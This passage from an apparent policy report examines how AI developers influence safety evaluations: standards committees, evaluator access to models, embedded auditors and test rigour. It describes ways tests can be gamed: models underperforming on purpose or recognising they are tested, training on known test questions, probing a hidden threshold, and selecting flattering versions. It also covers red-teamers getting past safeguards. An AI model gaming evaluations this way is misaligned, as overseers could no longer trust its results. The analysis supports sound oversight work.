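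The statistical method deals with part of the attendance problem. Ranganathan and Rosenkopf controlled for permanent differences between companies and between ballots, so a company that always objects, or a ballot that everyone dislikes, cannot explain the result. They also controlled for how often each company attended the relevant working group. But they measured votes and did not test whether the objections delayed or changed the standards. They inferred the companies' motives from their alliances, and some of the objections were surely sincere.

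Disagreements over money can slow a whole organisation. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards that run the internet. Its output slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard. Ranganathan and Rosenkopf cite a resulting delay of eight months. The internet also became more complicated over that decade, so commercial conflict may not explain the whole slowdown.

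The arguments within standards committees suggest that large companies don't simply get what they want, since a single bloc in control would have had less need to argue. But delay still benefits a company whose current product sells well. An eight-month argument would run past two of the quarterly test updates that Hassabis wants, and developers whose models already pass the old tests would have little reason to hurry.

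### Whether committees choose good technology

Other evidence suggests that standards bodies usually pick important inventions. In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations* (2008), Marc Rysman and Timothy Simcoe studied patents that companies had declared to standards bodies. Bekkers and colleagues report that Rysman and Simcoe found later inventors cited these patents much more often than patents in a comparison group. If committees only rewarded attendance, the patents in their standards should be cited about as often as others.

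However, inclusion in a standard can itself attract citations, because other engineers then have to build on the invention. Bekkers and colleagues limited this effect by counting citations only up to 2003. Companies took an average of seven years after applying for a patent to declare it essential, so most of the inventors who cited these patents could not have known they would be essential. The researchers still found that the patents had above-average technical value.

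*Patenting strategies and characteristics of declared inventions* reports similar findings for LTE. On average, declared patents covered more radical, complex and science-based inventions than undeclared ones. Companies tended to file narrower patents in the later stages of the standard. Some also seemed to keep inventions secret and delay their applications while they watched which way the committee was going.

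These findings fit with those of Kang and Bekkers if committees choose strong technology for the core of a standard and then admit many weaker patents around it. Bekkers and colleagues suspect that favours play a part. Small groups whose members know each other well usually make the technical decisions, and one company may accept another's trivial patent in return for the same treatment. In 2010 the chairman of ETSI's committee on intellectual property complained that "marginal patents" were increasing. Such patents can make a standard more complicated without improving it.

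Weiss and Sirbu (1990), as Leiponen summarises them, found that committees were more likely to adopt a technology if large companies sponsored it and if its sponsors submitted more technical contributions. Neither technical superiority nor the number of existing users made a significant difference, although the number of users should matter if committees favour established products. This suggests that size and effort helped more than incumbency did, though the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

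Essential patents did not protect the old leaders of the mobile industry for long. By 2011 Samsung and LG were the second- and third-largest phone makers, although they had hardly been active on the global market a decade earlier. Huawei had risen to second place in mobile network equipment, and Apple had also entered successfully. Bekkers and colleagues think the licensing rules help explain why patents no longer shut newcomers out. But the newcomers still had to pay for licences, and these were large companies with money to spend, so their success is weak evidence of how patents affected startups that never managed to make a phone.

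### How AI evaluation could favour large developers

None of these studies covers AI, and nothing in AI evaluation closely resembles an essential patent. A favourable standard would benefit a developer in other ways, such as by making its own testing cheaper or delaying its rivals. The telecommunications studies make it plausible that industry seats will lead to such standards, but this is still a prediction. There is no comparable public record of who proposed AI tests, who failed them and what they cost each developer.

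A committee might set a pass mark that suits existing products. Suppose the leading companies' models all refuse at least 95% of harmful requests in a test. A committee of those companies might settle on 95% because all their models can meet it, whether or not answering the remaining 5% is dangerous. A company could also propose a test that it already runs internally, which would leave it with less to change than its competitors. This would be the closest parallel to getting a patent into a standard, though the committee might accept the test without intending any favouritism, because nobody else had a working one to offer.

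Testing costs could also favour large companies, because much of the cost of testing a model does not depend on how many customers the developer has. In a hypothetical case, a $2 million evaluation would cost a developer with $20 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, but would cost a developer with $20 billion only 0.01%. Waiting for the result would also hurt the smaller company more if it had no other product to sell in the meantime. The disadvantage would mostly disappear if the standards body paid for testing out of fees that rose with revenue.

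Open-weight models are the hardest case. Axios reported that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would. Open-weight developers face a problem besides cost. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but a developer that has published the weights cannot do any of this for copies that other people run. No open-weight model could comply with a standard that required these safeguards.

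A strict test that fails more open-weight models than closed ones is not necessarily unfair. People who download a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities may be riskier than a closed one with the same capabilities. There would be more reason to suspect favouritism if the standard demanded account monitoring even for models too weak to cause serious harm, or if it ignored the ways attackers can get round the safeguards on closed models. To tell whether a standard reflects real risk or favouritism, evaluators would need to measure how much each model could actually help an attacker, and a committee of closed-model developers might have little interest in paying for that comparison.

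### Hassabis's answer to the critics

Hassabis's plan includes two protections against this kind of favouritism: representatives of open-source AI on the board, and an exemption for models below the frontier threshold.

The exemption is the more useful of the two because it would spare most small developers the costs that critics worry about. But the threshold depends on a model's benchmark scores, not the company's size. A small developer would lose its exemption as soon as its model became good enough to compete with the leaders, which is when the leaders would have most to gain from slowing it down. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover a startup that adapted somebody else's open-weight model. If the original was above the threshold, the adapted version might be too, and the startup could become a "Frontier Lab" without having trained a frontier model from scratch.

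Open-source board members could warn the others when a proposed rule was impossible to follow, but they could not block it without enough support from other members. They could also come from very different organisations. Google and Meta have published open-weight models, so a representative of open-source AI could come from one of the world's largest companies. A university group or a startup would probably have different concerns, particularly about cost.

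The companies planning the Standards Authority may not adopt even these protections. If the first round includes neither Meta nor many open-source developers, as 李 reported, those left out could become subject to a threshold they had no part in choosing if customers or governments came to rely on it.

The leading companies' enthusiasm for regulation is weak evidence of favouritism, because developers sincerely worried about dangerous models would also support testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's framework "excellent", and Axios observed that the people with the most money and computing power were lobbying hardest for rules. Some critics see this enthusiasm as a sign that the companies expect to benefit.

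The claim that the plan simply favours big companies is also hard to reconcile with the reported opposition of Meta and Nvidia, which are among the largest in the industry. Based on Ranganathan and Rosenkopf's results, it seems more useful to ask whose existing business a standard would build on and whose it would disrupt. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers and could lose sales if testing slowed some of them down. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already test their own models extensively and would probably have to change less.

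To make the critics' prediction testable from its first year, an AI standards body would need to publish who proposed each test, what the test cost each developer, how long each review took, and how often members and non-members failed. Failure rates alone would not be enough, because members' models might be safer. But researchers could check whether a developer's reviews became faster or cheaper after it joined the board, and whether new tests tended to resemble those that board members already used.

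## What developers let government evaluators see

Even a test that favours no company is of little use if evaluators can't run it on the right model in time. Developers mostly decide which models evaluators can test, and when. They might give evaluators the same login as any customer, a full copy of the model, or something in between.

### From the public product to the weights

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model could help somebody make a nerve agent. If they have only the public product and the model refuses their request for instructions, they learn something about its safeguards, but not whether the model could give correct instructions without them. If they spend a week trying to get round the safeguards and fail, a longer attempt might still succeed.

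A developer can also give evaluators a version of its model with reduced safeguards. It might switch off the filters that block dangerous questions, or provide a copy that it never trained to refuse. Evaluators can then measure what information the model can provide, which matters because an attacker may later find a way past the safeguards. Evaluators still need the ordinary version to test how well the safeguards work.

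Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. In the full version, evaluators might find that the model gave a wrong answer on purpose, or that it had recognized that it was being tested. Either would make a low score less reassuring. But a model can reach an answer for reasons it doesn't write down.

Evaluators need a company's internal documents and logs to answer some questions that they can't settle by querying the model. For example, the company might have run a safety test ten times and reported only the best result, or trained the model on the test questions. These records can also cover the months before release, when only the company's own staff and software are using the model.

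The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With these, evaluators can run the model on their own computers, study its internal calculations, and train it further to see how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards. The company also can't see what they ask the model. Developers have good reason to refuse, because a leak would give away the product. They can offer some of the same benefits by letting evaluators retrain or inspect the model on the company's servers, but then the company can see what they do.

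More access doesn't make up for too little time. Evaluators who get a model's weights two days before launch may well find less than evaluators who have a month with a version with reduced safeguards.

### The American agreements

The US centre's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

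The centre later renegotiated both agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The May 2026 agreements brought the number of companies to five. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American lab was taking part, but Meta was not among the five.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part, according to NIST. Its announcement mentions models with reduced safeguards, but not written reasoning, internal records or weights. NIST did not describe how the classified tests work, but they may require a copy of the model on a secure network, since evaluators could hardly send secret questions to a company's ordinary servers.

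No law requires any of the five to continue. The centre has done more than 40 evaluations, which shows that companies have been willing to cooperate, but not how much they let evaluators see each time. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't learn this from new reports either.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route to early access. The director of the NSA decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The NSA uses classified benchmarks for this, and a developer can ask for a decision while still building the model.

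If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it "for a period of up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose them together.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, as does the plan Hassabis published six weeks later. The window ends when the trusted partners get the model, rather than at the public launch. If the partners get it three weeks before the launch, evaluators who had the full 30 days could have 51 days before the public gets the model. But any warning they gave after day 30 would come when the partners already had it.

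The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

An earlier outline of the order gave the government 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the White House had postponed the signing amid industry concerns about overregulation, and that the final version scaled down federal oversight. The final order also ruled out using this part of it to create mandatory licensing. The administration already disliked regulation, so industry pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, companies apparently helped cut evaluators' time by up to two-thirds without a seat on any evaluation body.

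Agencies finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still secret in September. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public therefore can't tell whether developers are using the 30 days, or the framework at all.

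The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. NIST's experience with the NSA's random number generator is a good reason to take this objection seriously. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The government would still make the final decision.

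The framework is voluntary, but developers have reason to fear what might happen if they refuse, so their agreement to testing may not reflect goodwill alone. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration used export controls against Anthropic about ten days after signing the order, and that by July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

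### How Britain lost early access for 17 days

UK AISI has depended on voluntary access from the start, which has worried members of Parliament for years. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that the government promised in its response to put the institute on a statutory footing.

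It had not done so by 2026, but testing had gone ahead under the voluntary system. A minister told Parliament in April that the institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The system broke down in September, when a White House office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and limited it to American organisations. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

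The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that UK AISI can no longer take early access for granted.

This episode shows that Britain needs the consent of both the developer and the US government, since a good relationship with Anthropic did not help once Washington objected. Nobody has suggested that the institute's reports caused the episode, so it doesn't show that companies punish evaluators for harsh findings.

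A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It listed the lack of statutory powers for access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy and recommended how to close each one.

The committee treated the lack of a power to stop a release as a separate gap. A House of Lords exchange in June shows how evaluators can have early access while the company still decides whether to release. A member said UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

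A British access law might not have changed much in September. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company that the White House had told to withhold its model might have delayed its British launch instead. The law would at least have given refusal a legal consequence, which it does not have now.

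### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but the AI Act limits when it can use them. The Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can then request access through the developer's API or other technical means, including the source code.

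These powers are less useful for testing before launch. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the EU market, and a developer can release a model elsewhere first. The Commission also needs grounds for an evaluation, so it can't automatically get a month's access to every new model.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and four months of enforcement is too little to judge how well forcing companies to disclose information works. A determined company could hand over only what the Commission requested, so the Commission would need staff who knew what else to ask for.

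### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, two developers instead brought evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, the testing nonprofit, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

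OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Working alongside a developer's staff could reveal much more than an early copy of a model. Someone in that position can hear about a failed test or a disputed decision and ask to see the records, whereas an outside government evaluator may not know the records exist.

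Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.

A company with the right to redact has a fair claim to hide a password, a customer's name or instructions that would help an attacker. It has a much weaker claim to hide how many times a safeguard failed, though it might regard that as confidential too. Readers could judge redactions better if evaluators always marked where material was removed and could say whether it affected their conclusion.

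METR now works inside two direct competitors. It can compare their practices, which neither company can do alone, and it is probably less dependent on either one. It also has to keep each company's secrets from the other, and a dispute with one might worry the other.

Neither arrangement gives a government body any access of its own. The White House has instead encouraged more private auditing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditors will face the same temptation as the credit-rating agencies. Their usefulness will depend largely on what they can see and whether a company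 can dismiss them for their findings.

### Whether a seat gets more than a law would

Companies have given governments much that might be hard to obtain by law. A statute can require a developer to hand over a model or a named document, but it is harder to write one that makes engineers volunteer their most worrying test result or build a reduced-safeguards version that works well rather than barely. Lawmakers would also have to specify in advance what access they wanted, but testing techniques change every few months.

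None of the access described here is known to have depended on a company having a vote. CAISI got models with reduced safeguards through bilateral agreements, and UK AISI tested more than 30 models without company delegates on its advisory board. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access without publicly asking for control over them. These agreements are seats in the broad sense, but they are weak evidence for giving companies seats on a governing board.

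Because participation is voluntary, companies can negotiate the terms or leave. The Congressional Research Service warned that Executive Order 14409 could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short. Developers can influence all three, because they decide whether to join and how much of the 30 days to offer, and the order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers".

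A law could set a minimum level of access and let developers voluntarily agree to more. For example, it might require a developer to give evaluators every frontier model, in ordinary and reduced-safeguards versions, at least 30 days before release. The developer could still invite evaluators to inspect its logs or work in its offices. If the relationship broke down, evaluators would lose those extras but still get the models. Companies might become less candid once their lawyers were involved, which would be a real loss, but that seems a smaller risk than losing all early access because of a single request from the White House.

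The United States is best placed to pass such a law, because most of the companies concerned are American. Other governments could require access before a model goes on sale in their own markets, but only a large market like the EU has much chance of making a developer wait.

### What companies learn in return

The most obvious benefit to a company is free expert testing. SecureWorld reported that CAISI, in its early work with Anthropic, found ways to bypass the model's safeguards, which Anthropic then patched. Such testing also benefits the public, and a legal requirement would bring the same benefits as long as evaluators shared their findings.

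A developer may also learn what is in the tests. If evaluators run 200 dangerous questions on the developer's servers, the developer can record all 200. It could train its next model to refuse those questions, and the model would get a perfect score even if it still answered similar ones. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running the model on their own computers, holding some questions back, or making the developer agree not to keep records. Testing in classified environments may also help.

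The executive order could reveal a classified threshold in a similar way, because developers can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. A company that asked about several versions could work out roughly where the threshold was and stop just below it, while developers outside the framework would have to guess where it was. Stopping below the threshold might be good if the company made the model less dangerous, but bad if it only trained the model to do worse on the benchmark.

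Companies in the framework also help choose the trusted partners who get early access. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has no public criteria for this choice. Early access to a model that can find software flaws is valuable, so a developer could use its influence to favour important customers, whose competitors would have no published standard to appeal to.

SecureWorld argues that volunteers also help define what "safe AI" means for national security. It quotes a manager at a security company who thinks participation signals responsibility and also increases demand for the security products his industry sells.

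A company should learn little about its rivals from bilateral agreements. The government sees models from all five American developers, but each developer deals with it separately, and the executive order calls for nondisclosure requirements. The greater risk is that people change jobs and take what they know with them.

A company with a seat on a testing body's board could learn much more about its rivals. Under Hassabis's plan, a frontier lab would submit each new model for review shortly before release. Unless the body kept submissions and results from its industry members, they would learn that a rival was about to launch, and perhaps how capable its model was and which safeguards had failed. They could then launch their own models sooner or warn customers about the rival's problems. A developer that expected this might submit its model as late as the rules allowed or withhold its most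 sensitive records, and evaluators would then see less than they do under a private agreement.

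## How developer involvement affects the rigour of tests

Evaluators with good access still have to run a test that would find a danger if one existed. A developer can make any step of that work better or worse: choosing which risk to look for, building the test, drawing out as much of the model's ability as possible, deciding what counts as a pass, working until the time runs out, and interpreting the result.

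### Choosing the risk

A developer is usually the first to know what a new model does well. Its staff may have used the model for months before evaluators see it, and might have noticed that it is unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software. Evaluators who aren't told this could spend their few weeks of testing on chemistry instead.

A developer can also narrow what a test examines, sometimes just by supplying a definition. OpenAI explains in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". Using that definition made sense for checking whether the safeguards did what OpenAI intended, but it could not show whether the policies themselves allowed something dangerous.

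According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), American and British government testers also challenged the company's assumptions about risk and showed where it might need more evidence about the threats it was preparing for. Governments know things about real attackers that companies don't, and evaluators would waste some of that knowledge if they let the developer choose which risks to test.

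### Building the test

Hard tests are expensive to write, and developers have both the money and a reason to pay for them. Their funding can cause problems, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the questions, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, a new version of the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved.

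In January 2025 the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems or reveal who had paid for them.

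An Epoch AI employee apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post and said that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was genuine but could not vouch for it, because OpenAI had run the test itself.

The 50 withheld solutions are a useful protection because they can reveal whether a developer has trained its model on the other 250. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the problems, but its developer has trained it on the answers to 100 of the 250 available ones. The model gets those 100 right, plus 20% of the other 200, for a total of 140 out of 300, or 47%. On the 50 withheld problems, it gets only about 10 right, or 20%.

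Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers. Several people who replied to the post were more worried that a company that holds a test can run it on every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise its score, without training on any of the problems. Its competitors can't do this, so the test is no longer a fair comparison between companies.

FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, which companies want to show off. If a developer had seen the questions in a test for bioweapons knowledge, it would be tempted to make its model do badly on them. But Epoch AI had approached several funders before OpenAI, and FrontierMath might not have existed without OpenAI's money. If OpenAI had agreed, Epoch AI could have taken the money, kept the solutions to itself and told the mathematicians who was paying.

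### Drawing out what the model can do

A model can look harmless because evaluators used it badly. They may have written poor instructions, left out a tool the model needed, or stopped too soon. The developer's engineers often know which settings work best, so their advice can prevent a falsely reassuring result.

Test results also depend on how much computing power evaluators can use. In April 2026 UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported how Anthropic's new model did in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving as it approached that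 limit, so the institute expected it to do better with a higher one, and evaluators with a tenth of the tokens would have seen it do worse.

Evaluators also need to test each task enough times. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, evaluators who try five times will see no success 59% of the time. With 30 attempts, this falls to 4%. A developer can therefore make a test much more rigorous by supplying free computing power, or much less rigorous by limiting how many questions evaluators may ask.

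The best evidence that developers' help improves testing comes from joint work that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, but the team attacked the version OpenAI had already released. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

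UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the filters that detect harmful content. At Anthropic, government testers found several ways past the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of these, but after one discovery it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it.

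Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the testers unprotected versions of their models and internal documents about the safeguards. Anthropic also showed them the filters' scores as they worked, so they could tell how close a blocked attempt had come to succeeding and which changes were helping. OpenAI let testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

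Real attackers have none of these advantages, and OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. A developer's help therefore makes it easier to find weaknesses but can distort an estimate of how easily an outsider would find them. To estimate that accurately, evaluators also have to attack the product with no more help than an ordinary customer gets.

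Nearly all of what the public knows about this work comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) contains no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, though it confirms that the testers benefited from tools and details that are not public. Neither company listed any weaknesses it had left unfixed, and no one can say how many flaws the testers would have found without help. Still, the posts describe specific failures and repairs, and the testers seem very unlikely to have found as much with only the public products.

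OpenAI concluded that continuing work can be more valuable than a single test before each launch. The ChatGPT Agent flaws support this, since CAISI found them after the launch. But the conclusion is also convenient for developers, because they have no reason to delay a launch for a test that isn't tied to it.

### Which version gets tested

A test result applies only to the version that evaluators tested. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 UK AISI tried a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the April version. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, where the April version had failed. The rise from three to six could be luck. If the nine successes had fallen at random among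 the twenty attempts, there would have been a 37% chance of a difference at least that large between the two versions. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

A developer can also deliberately choose a flattering version of its model for testing. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site uses the votes to score each model. In April 2025 the organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version of Llama 4 that people could download to the site.

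*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on combined records of two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies had tested many versions privately, then published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site in the month before Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March. The study found none from academic laboratories.

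Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's organiser, LMArena, objected that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. They were, but a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the error. The two sides disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000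 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it complained that the researchers' original simulation depended entirely on how much variation they had assumed.

Much of the difference comes from the size of the error in each score. The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies imply a typical error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. With enough votes to reduce the typical error to 5 points, the best of 50 copies would score about 11 points too high, which is LMArena's figure. New votes after release would remove this kind of gain, as LMArena argued.

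They would not remove the gain from choosing a version that suits Arena's voters. LMArena thinks this gain is legitimate, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version that voters like best may not be the best at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions resembling those on the site. A model trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and one trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the site.

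Large companies also got more of this data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. LMArena responded that they had undercounted open models, which it put at 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

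LMArena also said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. It did not agree to publish the scores of withdrawn versions, which Singh and colleagues had called for, and Willison was disappointed that its first reply did not address this.

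Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on LMArena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. LMArena was defending its reputation, but it did not deny that companies could test many versions and keep most of the scores private.

In a safety test, a developer would look for the version of its model with the most reassuring score. If it could submit ten versions and withdraw nine, it might release one that did badly on the evaluators' bioweapons questions but would do well on similar questions they hadn't asked. Government evaluators can guard against this by recording every version they test, but they can't count versions that a developer tried on its own copy of the questions.

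### Setting the pass mark

Developers have information that evaluators need to set a sensible pass mark. A rule that made a model refuse every question about viruses would also block vaccine researchers, and only the developer can see how many of its customers ask such questions for good reasons. But a pass mark also depends on assumptions about what happens after release, and a developer may know that one of these assumptions is wrong and not tell the evaluators.

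The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency Amodei took as his model for AI, let Boeing employees do some of the certification work for the 737 MAX on its behalf. These "authorized representatives" were supposed to look after the FAA's interests while Boeing paid their salaries. The aircraft entered service in 2017, and two of them later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

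Business Jet Traveler reported that investigators for the committee's Democratic majority found several cases in which representatives had not given the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. Boeing also withheld information relevant to a federal assumption that pilots would react to a certain fault within four seconds, though no rule required Boeing to share it.

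The FAA found that the Boeing 737 Max met its existing standards, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, but House Transportation Committee investigators considered the aircraft unsafe. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

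A separate committee of five experts judged the FAA's certification process effective, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The senior Republican on the House committee said this disproved the claim that the whole system was broken. But the experts also thought that some of the assumptions behind certification were out of date. Both groups therefore agreed that an aircraft could pass on the basis of a bad assumption, although they disagreed about how much of the system to rebuild.

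The disaster shows how delegation can fail, because some of the people who knew about the problem worked for the company and their warnings never left it. One disaster can't show whether delegation usually makes certification worse, since manufacturers' employees also help to certify aircraft that fly safely. An AI evaluation body short of staff might likewise ask developers to run some of its tests. It would then need the engineers who ran them to report bad results directly to it, and it would need to protect those engineers from their employers.

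### Fixing the time allowed

The executive order and Hassabis's plan both give evaluators up to 30 days before a release. Evaluators facing a fixed deadline may finish too early. Researchers have studied this problem in drug approval.

A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies large fees, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines. Today it aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for the most important ones. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, so patients got new drugs sooner.

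In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study of whether the FDA's deadlines had made drug approvals less safe. They reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn or had to carry the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures from that July as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had omitted many too.

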